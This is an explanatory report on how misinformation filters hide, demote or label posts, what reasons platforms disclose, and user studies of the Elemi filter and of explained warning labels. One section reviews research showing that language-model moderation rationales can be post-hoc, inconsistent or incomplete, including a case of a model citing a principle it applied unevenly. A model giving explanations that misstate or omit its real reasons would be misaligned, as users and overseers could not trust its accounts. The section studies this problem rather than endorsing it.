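# How People Ask Why a Misinformation Filter Hid or Flagged a Post, and What Follows When the Reasons Stay Hidden

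## What misinformation filters do and what they could explain

A misinformation filter is software that hides, labels, demotes or removes posts it classifies as false or misleading. Social media platforms use these filters because people post far more than human fact-checkers can read. In the broad sense, misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever its author intended. Xiong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity*, list definitions that differ on intent, some of which limit the word to honest mistakes and use "disinformation" for deliberate falsehood. The broad sense fits what filters do because they rarely have good evidence about intent.

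Each decision affects a reader, whose feed the software filters, and an author, whose post it acts on. Neither usually learns how the software made the decision. In *SoK*, Singhal, Ling and colleagues (2022) compared moderation on fourteen platforms and reported that most do not publish details of the tools they use to detect misinformation.

In an invented example, an account called Millbrook Watch posts, "Mill Road bridge shut this morning, inspectors found cracks. Share before the council deletes this!" The post is true, but the council has not updated its website in the three hours since the bridge closed.

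### Four things a filter can do to a post

What the two people see depends on the action, and to some extent on the platform.

| Action | What a reader sees | What the author sees |
|---|---|---|
| Remove | Nothing, or a placeholder where the post was | The post missing from the account, with or without a notice |
| Hide behind a cover | A warning page or panel; one click reveals the post | Often the post as usual, unless a notice arrives or the author looks from another account |
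| Demote | Nothing unusual; the post sits lower in the feed or never turns up | The post in its place, perhaps with fewer views than expected |
| Label | The post with a short warning attached | Usually the same label |

Singhal and colleagues call removal hard moderation and the other three soft moderation, because those leave the post available to anyone determined to find it. Their example of a cover is Reddit's quarantine, which applies to whole communities and shows visitors a warning page before they choose whether to go on.

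The public ranks these actions much as platforms do. In *Remove, Reduce, Inform* (Atreja, Hemphill and Resnick, 2023), American crowd workers rated 368 news articles, with 54 ratings for each, balanced between liberals, conservatives and others. Raters wanted warnings on the most articles, demotion on fewer and removal on the fewest. They often disagreed, even after each had searched for corroborating evidence. On 146 of the articles, between 30% and 70% of raters wanted a warning. So many well-informed people may agree with an author who objects to a label, and even a good explanation will not persuade everyone.

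Demotion is the hardest of the four to notice. A demoted post looks normal to its author, and low view counts have many other causes. Atreja and colleagues made their raters pass a quiz on what the actions meant, partly because many users have only a vague idea of how ranked feeds work. People call it a shadow ban when a platform restricts the visibility of a post or an account without telling its owner. Lim and Perrault (2024), in *Effects of Automated Misinformation Warning Labels*, note that platforms have used automated fact-checking largely to demote or remove posts and much less to label them. If that still holds, most automated decisions have been of the kinds that show users the least.

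Warning labels on some posts can lead readers to believe unlabeled posts more, which researchers call the implied truth effect. A filter never catches everything, but a reader who has seen some warnings may take a missing one as a sign that somebody checked the post.

### Five ways to detect a misleading post

Researchers sort detection methods into five strategies. These strategies describe systems that researchers have built, and a platform may combine them or do something else.

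A knowledge-based filter compares a post's claims with a store of known facts. *A Survey of Fake News* (Zhou and Zafarani, 2018) describes a scheme that reduces each claim to a subject, a predicate and an object, and looks for the same triple in the store. A post saying that the Mill Road bridge is closed becomes (Mill Road bridge, status, closed). If that triple is missing, the result depends on which assumption the designers chose. Under a closed-world assumption the claim is false, and under an open-world assumption it is unknown. Under a local closed-world assumption it is false if the store holds a different status for the bridge, and unknown if it holds none. If the bridge closed today and the store still has yesterday's entry listing it as open, two of the three assumptions produce a false positive, meaning that the filter treats an accurate post as misinformation. Breaking news is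 especially prone to this error because, as *Fake News Detection on Social Media* (Shu, Sliva and colleagues, 2017) points out, existing knowledge bases may lack the evidence to check new events.

**Source.** The software looks at who posted and who shared the post. Shu and colleagues list an account's age, follower count and number of posts among the useful signals. If Millbrook Watch opened last month and has forty followers, it scores badly.

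The software measures **propagation**, meaning how fast and how widely a post spreads, and through whom. One method links two users when the second follows the first and posts the same news later, then studies the shape of the resulting network. Useful local news can also spread fast, for example when neighbours need to know which road to take.

**Stance.** People express opinions about whether a post is true through replies, likes and other reactions. Several replies like "I drove over it last night" would count against the bridge post.

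Style-based detection usually relies on signals such as sensational headlines, inflammatory wording and clickbait. It is meant to catch sentences like "Share before the council deletes this!", but here that sentence appears above an accurate report.

Users can inspect only some of what a filter uses. In an experiment covered in a later section, Lim and Perrault put detection strategies on warning labels but left out stance and style because users can see those for themselves. Anyone can read a post's replies and notice an exclamation mark. A profile page may show when an account opened, and a share counter gives a rough idea of spread. But the platform keeps the account's record of earlier flags, the path the post took from user to user, the contents of the fact store and the weight the software gave each signal. Without the weights, even a user who could see every signal couldn't tell which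 one led the filter to hide or flag the post.

Sometimes nobody has a clear list of the signals a filter uses. Singhal and colleagues describe many detectors that use neural networks, which learn patterns from examples so that engineers don't have to choose the signals by hand. Such a detector can give the bridge post a high score without the reason being written anywhere in the system.

### What a platform could disclose

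"Explaining" a decision can mean several things, and a platform can do one without the others. For the bridge post, suppose the filter demoted it because the fact store had the bridge open:

- **That it acted:** "We are showing your post to fewer people."
- **Who or what decided:** "Software made this decision. No person reviewed it."
- **A post-level explanation**, the reason why this particular post was acted on: "Your post says that Mill Road bridge is closed. Our records show it as open."
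- **The evidence:** a link to the council's road page, with the time of its last update, 6 p.m. yesterday.
- **A system-level explanation**, a general description of how the filter reaches its decisions: "We compare claims about public services with official sources, and also consider the account's history and how fast a post spreads."

The system-level description would be equally true of thousands of other posts, so it does not show the author which factor mattered this time. The post-level explanation does, but it leaves the author to guess which records the platform means. Only the evidence exposes the mistake, because anyone can see from it that the page predates the closure. European Union law already requires platforms to send authors a statement of reasons when they restrict content, and courts as well as designers have a say in how much that statement must contain.

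With only the first notice, the author of the bridge post knows little more than that the post criticised the council and was demoted. The obvious inference is that the council had it suppressed. Researchers call this a folk theory, a user's informal account of how a hidden system works, based on what the user has seen. Although folk theories can be right, this one is wrong, and the author can see no evidence against it.

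Platforms have a reason to disclose less. Xiong and colleagues describe attackers who rewrite deceptive posts with little effort and probe moderation systems for their limits, while defenders must spend resources on every check. A platform that published how fast a post must be shared before it is demoted would help these attackers. This objection is strongest against disclosing thresholds and weights, and much weaker against showing an author a link to an out-of-date web page.

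### When a language model writes the reason

Most user studies of filters were done before large language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, became common in moderation. An older classifier learns from thousands of posts that people have sorted into acceptable and unacceptable. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that such a classifier is not given the policy behind the sorting. It infers a boundary from the examples and typically returns a label and a score. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models instead take a written policy and a post, and return a decision with their reasoning. A platform can rewrite the policy and apply it the same day, without retraining the model.

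A platform that filters posts with a language model can also ask it for a reason each time. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes outputs that give only a 0 or 1, a rule number, or a rationale of a sentence or two. Because of the cost, OpenAI advises using small, cheap classifiers to pick out the posts that the larger model will examine. It also says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate. A filter that works in these stages can give a reason for its decision on every post that reaches the language model, but it can't explain why the small classifier picked out that post.

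Platforms are moving toward moderation by language models. Meta said that these models were beginning to outperform people in select policy areas (WYSU, 2025). In March 2026 it was testing moderation tools built on them while cutting back on outside moderators, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, citing the Financial Times, reported that the models had replaced half of all human review requests and that Meta planned to replace nine in ten for some types of content by the end of 2026. All three reports cover moderation in general, and none gives a figure for misinformation.

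*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested models on posts from the social network Bluesky for harms such as pornography and threats, but not for falsehood. On random posts, the best model scored 0.60 on F1, a measure that combines the share of violations a system catches with the share of its flags that are correct. Bluesky's own system scored 0.22. But the best model's precision was only 0.55, so just over half of its flags matched the judgement of human annotators.

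The team also asked models to justify their decisions by citing the policy, which has 177 rules. Two of the models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, left about half of the rules uncited. They tended to cite the same rules when they agreed on a post and different rules when they disagreed. On some posts, Gemma 4 cited the definition of rudeness and labeled the post rude, while Qwen 3.5 cited the exceptions and labeled it safe. The citations don't show whether each model applied the rule it cited or reached a verdict first and then found a rule to match.

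The second possibility is worth taking seriously. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, repeats the researcher Sarkar's argument that a model produces its explanation by the same process as its answer, with no access to information about how it arrived at that answer. A rationale is more text that fits the context, which now includes the verdict. OpenAI's guide tells developers to have the model decide first and then justify the decision briefly. The model may reason at length before it decides, but the short rationale comes afterwards and cannot have shaped the decision.

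Devasier (2026), in *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, tested this on fact-checking with a small model that fills in all parts of its answer together instead of writing from left to right. The verdict settled within the first few steps, well before the justification was complete. Devasier then held a wrong verdict fixed and let the model write the justification around it. The justification contradicted the verdict and supported the correct answer in 44% of cases. In the other 56% it supported the wrong verdict, usually through faulty logic and sometimes with invented facts. Justifications could also influence the verdict. When Devasier supplied ones written by people and left only the verdict open, the model was right 97.1% of the time. These percentages come from one small model of an unusual type, so they may not apply to the models that platforms use.

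The best evidence on the other side comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reasoned that an honest explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They measured how often observers (themselves language models) predicted correctly with and without the explanation, and divided the gain by the room for improvement:

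(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If observers are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 85% with it, the score is 0.25, because the explanation removed a quarter of their errors. Across 18 models, on questions about health, business and ethics, the score ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. A model's own explanations also helped observers more than those from a different model that had given the same answer, which is evidence against the view that they are pure invention. But between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled every observer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to have a car drive straight into four men rather than swerve and kill four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve.

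A generated reason carries real information about the model, but some reasons are misleading, and a post's author cannot tell whether the one they receive is. Consistency across similar posts would be a clue, but an author sees only one decision. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) compared many chatbot refusals, some of which cited misinformation. The stated grounds were applied so unevenly to similar content that the researchers did not take them at face value.

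The gap widens when one system decides and another explains. A platform could keep its old classifier and have a language model write the notices, so the model would be explaining decisions it didn't make. In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda (2026) gave five models decisions already made about job applicants, patients, borrowers and defendants and asked only for explanations. Changing the person's name, and with it the apparent race, gender or age, changed the length, tone and certainty of the explanations. The main tests count differences in either direction, so they show that the wording depends on something other than the decision, but they don't by themselves show that one group regularly fares worse.

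An explanation can give a true reason for a decision and still omit what the person needs to know to reverse it. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar (2026) had 20 language models explain refusals by rule systems for computer access and American public benefits, where the exact grounds are known. One family was refused public housing because its assets were too high and, separately, because it owned a suitable home. The model mentioned only the assets, so a family that dealt with those and reapplied would be refused again. Of 17,859 explanations that cited at least one true reason in full, 37% left out enough that no change to the facts they cited would have reversed the refusal. Asking the models to list every rule that applied narrowed the gap between accurate and sufficient explanations for every open model that had one. Misinformation filters seldom have rules this exact, but their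 notices can have the same problem. If the bridge post contradicts the fact store and Millbrook Watch also has too many earlier flags, a notice that mentions only the contradiction is accurate, but an author who waits for the council to update its page and posts again will be demoted a second time.

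## Elemi: a filter that hid tweets and the users who tried to work out its rules

*Exoskeleton for the Mind* (Kim, Ueno and colleagues, 2023) describes Elemi, a misinformation filter for Twitter that the team built to run in a web browser. It hid tweets containing misinformation behind a cover marked with a blue, cat-like character. Readers could reveal a tweet with one click, and could also open an explanation of why Elemi had hidden it, which referred to fact-checks. In December 2021, the team tested Elemi with 17 Japanese adults who had used Twitter at least once.

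Elemi could not detect false claims. The team had wanted it to fact-check tweets live but decided that this would be a project in its own right, so two researchers did the work by hand. They searched for COVID-19 tweets with 26 keywords, such as "vaccine danger" and "mRNA poison", checked the tweets against government material and news reports, and kept those on which they agreed. They then randomly chose 15 true tweets and 15 false ones from these, and Elemi covered the false ones. The team did not tell participants about the manual checking, because it wanted to see how people would react to a filter that seemed to work by itself.

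Each participant practised thinking aloud for five minutes on tweets about cats, then read through the COVID-19 timeline while saying whatever came to mind. They could use Elemi or ignore it. A questionnaire and an interview followed, and the session took about an hour.

Elemi therefore made no mistakes by the researchers' standard. A participant who objected to one of its choices was disagreeing with two people who had looked up the claim. Filters on real platforms make mistakes, so their users have more to object to.

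### Guessing the criteria

Sixteen of the 17 participants wondered how Elemi chose which tweets to hide. They looked for clues in the author's profile, the tweet's tone and slang, and whether it quoted anything. Nine raised it as a problem that the filtering did not match their own criteria. Some of the mismatches involved tweets that Elemi had not hidden. P1, a participant in Kim and colleagues' study, said of one such tweet, "this tweet hasn't been deleted, but I honestly don't believe it."

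P8 had the opposite trouble with a tweet that Elemi had covered. P8 reasoned roughly that the author didn't seem like someone who would publish inaccurate information, and that the tweet looked credible because it used foreign data in English, or perhaps a summary of a paper. P8 therefore expected the tweet to be accurate and was surprised to learn that it wasn't.

Each step is a sensible way to judge a tweet, but the two researchers had instead checked whether the claim agreed with government documents and press reports. The author's manner doesn't settle that, since a careful author can misread a paper and a rude account full of slang can post the correct vaccination figures. Elemi would also have covered the same claim from a stranger with no profile picture, so P8 could not have learned from the profile why it covered this tweet.

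The cues were also misleading because they were partly reliable. While collecting tweets, the researchers noticed that the true ones usually cited government data or research articles and that the false ones tended to lack evidence. A participant who thought Elemi covers tweets without citations would therefore have been right most of the time. P8's tweet was an exception that counts against this theory but doesn't show what the right one might be. To find out, P8 would have needed to see the same claim from a respectable author and from a dubious one, and then two different claims from the same author. A reader with a fixed timeline can't set up these comparisons, though authors can try something similar by posting variations, as TikTok users do when they suspect demotion.

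People probably looked at profiles and tone because that is how they judge tweets themselves. In an earlier study, *Finding Strategies Against Misinformation in Social Media* (2022), Urakami, Kim and colleagues held focus groups with 15 people, using arguments about face masks as the example. Ten said they went by the credibility of the source, including the poster's political background. Others looked for stock phrases, and one estimated that about 80% of posts urging people to share "as much as you can" were fake. Seven admitted that it was often hard to tell and that they then relied on intuition ("you just know"). Fourteen agreed that checking other sources was a good idea, but when Kim and colleagues watched people judge tweets in a later study, only about a third searched outside Twitter, while well over half opened the author's profile. If people assume that a filter judges as they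 do, it makes sense that nine Elemi users saw its choices as errors.

The users' guesses would have been right for some filters. TrustyTweet, a browser plug-in for Twitter built by Hartwig and Reuter (2019), flagged six cues that anyone can see, including runs of capital letters, excessive punctuation and a default profile picture. It highlighted the part of the tweet that set off each warning. In the main test, 13 of 16 people found it helpful and none felt patronised, although three said they could spot such things without it. Kim and colleagues cite TrustyTweet as a model for explaining what a filter does, but its warnings are easier to explain because the cues are already on the screen.

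Seven participants in the pilot worried that Elemi was biased and drew only on official or "anti-COVID-19" information. This folk theory was close to the truth, because government material was one of the two kinds of source the researchers used. P17 also feared that the choice of what to show or block might be arbitrary, but two people had checked each tweet and had to agree. Explaining the procedure would have reassured P17 about arbitrariness and confirmed what the others suspected about official sources. Whether relying on official sources amounts to bias is a separate question, which this explanation would not settle for people who distrust a health ministry.

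### An explanation that most people found too thin

Elemi users could open an explanation for any covered tweet, but Kim and colleagues concluded that most people found these "surface-level" accounts of fact-checking insufficient. The researchers report how often people uncovered tweets but not how often they opened explanations, so some of the people who guessed at the filter's rules may never have opened one.

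Elemi explained only the individual tweets it covered, so even a participant who opened every explanation would have had questions left. P1 disbelieved a tweet that Elemi had left uncovered, but there was no explanation to open. Nothing on the screen showed whether Elemi had checked that tweet and found it accurate or had never checked it. A system-level explanation ("two people checked all 30 tweets") would have answered this, but it would also have spoiled the experiment.

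The pilot cannot show whether the explanations helped, because every participant had access to them. Without them, people might have been even more suspicious, or might have thought about the filter less. Thinking aloud also encourages guessing. A person asked to keep talking about a feed with a blue cat in it will probably wonder why the cat is there, whereas most people scroll in silence. The figure of 16 out of 17 is therefore good evidence that people can readily come up with theories about a filter, but poor evidence of how often they do so at home.

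*Reliability Matters* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2024) made the comparison that the pilot lacks, testing an AI system's warnings with and without explanations in three online experiments with 2,692 people. People trusted the warnings more when there was no explanation. The explanations may also have made them suspect that the system was missing false posts, which was P1's worry about Elemi. The system's reliability strongly affected both how well people spotted misinformation and how much they trusted the system. Lower trust is not always a bad result, because a reason gives the reader something to disagree with, and trusting a system less is the right response if it is often wrong.

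Explanations can also work as intended. Mohseni, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning Explanations to Prevent Overtrust in Fake News Detection*, trained four detectors whose workings people can inspect, and found that explanations helped users form a suitable picture of the system and adjust their trust to its limits. Those users had a real mechanism to learn about, whereas Elemi's users were trying to work out the rules of software that made no decisions.

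### Following the filter without knowing why

Suspicion was common in the pilot, but some of the same people also deferred to Elemi. Four participants who hesitated to trust certain tweets said they would follow its decision without knowing the reason for it. P11 would have accepted a decision even if the tweet was right and Elemi was wrong.

P1 disbelieved one tweet that Elemi had not hidden but said of another, "I may believe this tweet because it's not hidden by this tool." P6 reasoned in the same way. Both are examples of the implied truth effect. P1 may have trusted Elemi on claims that were hard to judge and overruled it on claims where P1 already had a view, though two remarks are not enough to tell. If P1 did, an unexplained filter has the most influence where its user is least able to notice a mistake.

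Better explanations also risk making users more deferential. Kim, Vaughan and Liao (2025) studied how people use answers from language models, and warn that simply including an explanation can raise trust whether or not the answer deserves it. Like Elemi's designers, they began by asking people to think aloud, then ran a large controlled experiment based on what those 16 participants had said. According to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), explanations alone increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while cited sources and inconsistencies in the explanations reduced reliance on wrong ones. Answering questions is different from judging tweets, but the result suggests that a filter's explanation should include something the reader can check.

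Kim and colleagues also asked the pilot's 17 participants whether they would use Elemi again, and they report two different counts. In one passage, eight people were willing and seven unwilling, but in another, ten were willing. Both may be correct, because the first count adds up to 15, the number left after excluding two participants who had misunderstood what Elemi was for (one thought that it had generated the whole timeline). The published averages fit all 17. On a seven-point scale, willing people rated Elemi's usefulness 5.10 and unwilling people 3.71, and the overall average of 4.53 is correct only if ten people were willing and seven unwilling. So the averages seem to include the two people whom the team says it left out, both of whom were willing to use Elemi again despite misunderstanding it.

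### The pull of a covered tweet

On average, participants uncovered 43% of the tweets that Elemi had hidden. Some wanted to check on the filter, but many were just curious. Nine said that the covers drew their attention more as they went on. Eight enjoyed reading misinformation and found it funny. P1 wanted to see what the conspiracy theory was. P4 wondered whether the covering might be "a ploy by someone who wants to spread such radical ideas", a folk theory that the filter works as advertising. But five participants liked that the cover prepared them to think before they read.

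Kaiser, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting Security Warnings to Counter Online Disinformation*, found a similar rate in a different setting. They asked students to look up facts on Google and put a full-page warning in front of one of the two websites that held the answer. The students clicked through in 18 of 40 cases, or 45%, though they could have gone to the other site. A follow-up with 238 online workers compared eight warning designs. All of them changed behaviour, apparently regardless of how well people understood the warning or how much harm they feared. The team suggests that such warnings may work mainly by being a nuisance. If Elemi's covers worked the same way, the 57% of tweets that stayed covered don't show that participants accepted the reason for covering them.

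Covers on upsetting pictures do less to stop people from looking. Simister, Bridgland and Takarangi (2024), in *To look or not to look*, showed people a series of images, with some of the negative ones behind blurred screens like Instagram's. Most people uncovered the first screened image they saw, and many went on to uncover more. In an earlier study, about 85% uncovered a single screened picture. People don't read misinformation for quite the same reasons they look at distressing photographs, so the only finding that applies to both is that covers tempt people to look.

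People seem less drawn to look behind a cover when it says what is there. *Adding brief content-related information to sensitive-content screens* (2025) reports that short descriptions on the screen reduce how often people view negative images, and that brief ones cause no extra anxiety. A misinformation filter could print the claim on the cover ("says that masks breed germs; health ministry data contradict this"). This would satisfy some of the curiosity and give the reason without a click. But it would also repeat the claim to everyone who scrolled past. Kim and colleagues worried about repetition because people tend to find a false statement more accurate when they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect.

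According to *Meaningful Context, a Red Flag, or Both?* (2022), readers heed covers more than tags placed under a post, but covers may also make them feel that the platform is "biased" or "punitive". P13 had this reaction to Elemi. P13 argued that people should decide for themselves which opinions to accept, and that a filter that decides for its users leaves them no different from people deep in conspiracy theories. P3 wanted Elemi to comment on bad tweets instead of hiding them.

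### A second version with more reasons

Kim and colleagues redesigned the filter in response to the complaints. The new version blurred a false tweet instead of covering it completely. Readers could still open an explanation and reveal the tweet, but the explanation now cited specific fact-checking sources. In the unblurred tweet, Elemi struck out the false passages in red, and readers could hover over one for a further explanation. Together, these explained the decision on each tweet much more fully than the pilot had.

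The team said beforehand that blurring might turn readers away, as camouflage does, or attract them because it was new in the feed, and that they could not predict which. *Understanding the Perceptions of Trigger Warning and Content Warning on Social Media* (2025), a study of American users, reports that a blurred image whose shapes and colours remain visible can make people want to see the rest.

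The experiment ran from May to September 2022 with 57 people in three groups of 19. One group used the blurring version, a control group used ordinary Twitter, and the third used a version that neither hid nor judged tweets. In the third version, an animated Elemi sat next to the share button. Anyone who clicked it had to say how accurate the tweet was and why, and then saw a graph of other users' supposed answers. All three groups read 20 true tweets and 10 false ones and judged each aloud. About two weeks later, 49 of the 57 repeated the task with the same false tweets but half of the true ones replaced.

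The numbers for the blurring version and the control group are small enough to set out in full.

| | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| People using the blurring version | 19 | 17 |
| Uncovered at least one false tweet | 7 | 12 |
| Uncovered all or nearly all of them | 7 | 8 |
| Disagreed with Elemi | 2 | 4 |
| False tweets judged correctly, among those who uncovered any | 96% | 81% |
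| False tweets judged correctly, control group | 85% | 83% |

The differences in accuracy between the groups were not statistically significant in either session. This is a weak test of the fuller explanations, because the blurring group's scores on false tweets come only from people who chose to unblur and read them. In the first session, seven of the 19 people did so, and they may have differed from the rest in ways that affect accuracy.

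Eight of the 12 participants who unblurred tweets in the second session wrote that they doubted Elemi's transparency or explanations, even though it now cited sources and marked the offending words. One doubted "the authenticity of the agent's judgment", and another found the sources rather scarce. Two people who never unblurred a tweet were pleased with Elemi's explanations.

People may come to doubt a filter's reasons by examining them closely, but it is just as plausible that they examine the reasons because they already doubt the filter. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that participants who trusted an AI system less made more use of the underlying evidence. One said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed." Kim and colleagues did not measure trust before people used the filter, so their eight doubters could have had doubts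 from the start.

Some of the people who uncovered tweets were just curious, as in the pilot. P31 wrote, "Using an agent arouses interest in the fake news it's hiding." In the second session, participants also saw the same ten blurred tweets again after two weeks, which may partly explain the rise from seven people to 12.

The version that withheld its judgement did no better. Only one of the 19 users used it in the first session. By the second session, 14 of 17 had tried it, and 11 of those 14 found it hard to use. Seven complained that it lacked objectivity and offered only opinions. Users of this version asked for facts, but many of those who got a verdict and sources were also dissatisfied.

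The original paper's text swaps two of the blurring version's scores, giving 5.24 for usability and 68.3 for usefulness. The table has them the other way round and must be right, since the usefulness scale stops at seven and the usability scale runs to 100. The blurring version scored higher on both measures than the version that asked for opinions, which got 4.37 for usefulness and 53.8 for usability. The team also says that people rated the blurring version much higher than the pilot version, but its usability score was only slightly higher (68.3, up from 66.9), and the raters were different people.

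### Did the doubters doubt more?

In the blurring group, the number of people who disagreed with the filter doubled between the sessions. Kim and colleagues call this the amplified disbelief effect, and propose that people who mistrust an agent at the start will mistrust it more with use. If true, this would mean that a filter cannot win over its sceptics by giving them time and reasons.

The number doubled from two people to four, but the paper does not say whether the first two were among the later four. If they were, two people changed their minds, both toward doubt. If the direction of each change were as random as a coin toss, both would go toward doubt a quarter of the time.

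The number of people who uncovered at least one tweet also grew, from seven in the first session to 12 in the second. If everyone who disagreed was in that group, the share who disagreed was 29% (two of seven) in the first session and 33% (four of 12) in the second, so the number who disagreed rose mainly because more people had read the hidden tweets.

Kim and colleagues write that people with doubts the first time were inclined to feel "twice as doubtful" the second time. Even a solid doubling in the number of doubters would not show this, because it would not measure how strongly each person doubted on both occasions. The closest measure in the published results is the usefulness rating, which fell only from 5.43 to 5.24 in the blurring group.

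The drop in accuracy from 96% to 81% may also come down to a couple of participants, although it looks like better evidence. The standard deviation rose from 0.05 to 0.34. Ten people who scored about 96% and two who rejected nearly every one of Elemi's verdicts would produce roughly that average and spread. Two such people are worth a designer's attention, but the effect is a hypothesis until someone repeats the study with several hundred participants, which should be done.

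### When the sources were on show

A third study by the same group, *Trust and Reliance in Consensus-Based Explanations from an Anti-Misinformation Agent* (Ueno, Kim and colleagues, 2023), points to a different pattern. The researchers tested 35 Japanese Twitter users in 2022 with a version of Elemi that hid nothing. A banner beside each false tweet said that other users had disputed it and listed one or three of their tweets, along with the sources they relied on. The researchers had again checked everything by hand, so Elemi was always right.

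Participants first rated each tweet from 0 (completely wrong) to 100 (completely right) without Elemi, and then rated it again with the banners. The team measured reliance as the share of the distance that a person moved toward Elemi's verdict, which was always 0:

(second rating − first rating) ÷ (Elemi's verdict − first rating)

Someone who moved from 80 to 20 would score 0.75. People relied on Elemi significantly more when three tweets cited three different sources than when all three cited the same one, but their stated trust in Elemi was about five out of seven in both cases. A questionnaire about trust alone would therefore have missed the effect of evidence quality on what people did.

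Few people in this study asked about the rules. Three comments, in answer to two questions, were about the agent's algorithm or criteria, and one of these asked how it found users with opposing views. Far more people commented on sources, with 20 answers to the question about Elemi's data dealing with how reliable the tweets and websites were. One person was unsure whether the sites could be trusted, and another found it suspicious that the data kept coming from the same organisation. A few people reported that their trust grew, the reverse of amplified disbelief ("I was skeptical in the beginning, but I trusted it in the end").

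Showing the evidence may have moved people's questions from the filter's hidden logic to the quality of its sources, which readers can at least check. But unlike the pilot, the third study hid no tweets, collected written comments afterwards instead of recording people as they read, and asked them directly about the data. Any of these differences could have changed what people asked about.

Some of the tweets that Elemi cited as evidence had disappeared by the time participants tried to view them, which the researchers attributed to the upheaval after Elon Musk bought Twitter. With no reason given, one participant suspected that a tweet was gone because it was false. Twelve comments dealt with misuse or over-reliance. In one, a participant said that Elemi "almost made me decide that the information was false without checking the link."

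Language models have since removed the obstacle that made the researchers sort tweets by hand. *Verify as You Go* (2026) describes Aletheia, a browser extension that uses a language model to retrieve evidence and explain in plain language why a story may be false. Its developers tested it with 250 people. Such a tool can check any post on request, so it could also give reasons for leaving a post alone, which P1 lacked.

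## Warning labels that say how or why software flagged a post

The Elemi studies involved a few dozen people at most, and none of them compared warnings with and without explanations. Other researchers have made that comparison with hundreds of people, usually by showing them real headlines formatted as social media posts and asking which they believe or would share. According to *Fact-check?* (2026), reviews of the research find that warning labels (flags) can reduce both belief in false claims and the sharing of them. The effect of adding an explanation is less clear, partly because researchers have put very different things on labels and called them explanations.

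### Describing the system on every label

Epstein, Foppiani and colleagues (2021), in *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?*, tested a system-level explanation. They showed 1,473 Americans ten true and ten false headlines and asked how likely they would be to share each one, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 6 (extremely likely). The control group saw no labels. The plain-label group saw a short label on each false headline saying that a system combining human raters and AI had judged it false. In the explained-label group, every label also carried the same explanation of how the system worked, including how it vetted its raters.

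The team measured sharing discernment, which is how much more willing people are to share true posts than false ones. In the control group the difference was 0.267 points. Plain labels increased it by 0.135 points and explained labels by 0.217. Readers can roughly reconstruct the average scores from the published model, assuming it uses false headlines as its baseline, as such models usually do.

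| | False headlines | True headlines | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | 3.20 | 3.47 | 0.27 |
| Plain labels | 3.05 | 3.45 | 0.40 |
| Explained labels | 3.04 | 3.52 | 0.48 |

On this reading, the explanation added almost nothing to the plain label's effect on false headlines, and the extra discernment came from true headlines, which had no label. The implied truth effect would produce this pattern, since someone told ten times how a system checks posts may assume that an unmarked post has passed the check. That assumption was safe in the experiment, but on a real platform readers would also trust every false post that the filter missed. Epstein and colleagues mention an earlier experiment that weakened the implied truth effect by marking some verified headlines as true, but such verdicts are rare. Only 11% of PolitiFact's fact-checks and 29% of Snopes's end in "true" or "mostly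 true", according to *Fact-check?*.

Explained labels have not been proven to work better than plain ones. Epstein and colleagues' statistical model produces a large set of plausible values for the difference between the two gains. In 11% of them the difference was below zero, meaning that the explained label did worse (a Bayesian p of 0.110). Under this model, the odds are about eight to one that the explanation helped, which is encouraging but falls short of the usual 5% threshold. The estimated difference is also small, less than a tenth of a point on a six-point scale. The team says that only a larger study could settle the matter.

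The comparison was also narrower than the group names suggest, because the plain-label group had read a statement about how the system worked before seeing any headlines. The experiment therefore compared reading about the system once with reading about it again on every label. This may be why the two groups did not differ reliably when asked how well the labels had helped them understand the process.

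The two groups did not differ significantly in trust either, as measured by six questions about the labeling system's ability, goodwill and integrity. Among more attentive participants, those who saw the explanation reported slightly lower trust, though this could be chance.

Some participants in both label groups said they had seen no warning, and some in the control group remembered one. People in the plain-label group were more likely to recall an explained label than a plain one, perhaps because they were thinking of the statement at the start. Participants were taking a survey about headlines, with nothing else to look at, so people scrolling through a feed will probably miss more warnings.

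Explanations seemed to help some groups more than others, notably people who were older, more conservative, less educated or more inclined to rely on intuition. Epstein and colleagues tested several characteristics without correcting for the number of tests, so these differences are tentative and need testing in another study.

### A system that never made mistakes

Epstein and colleagues wanted to separate people's reactions to labels from the accuracy of any particular system, so their imaginary system labeled every false headline and no true ones. Under those conditions, anything that makes people obey labels also improves their discernment between true and false headlines, and a persuasive explanation can do no harm.

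Real filters flag some accurate posts. Suppose a filter flags 100 posts, of which 80 are false and 20 accurate, and an explanation raises the share of flags that readers obey from 50% to 70%. Readers then hold back 16 more false posts and four more accurate ones. If half of the flagged posts were accurate, the explanation would suppress as many accurate posts as false ones. An experiment in which every label is correct can show that an explanation persuades readers, but a platform also needs to know whether it persuades them more when the filter is right than when it is wrong.

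People follow mistaken verdicts. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) found that wrong verdicts from language models significantly changed what people believed, as an earlier experiment had. A literature review, *Belief in False Information* (2026), lists blind trust in inaccurate flags among the side effects of labeling.

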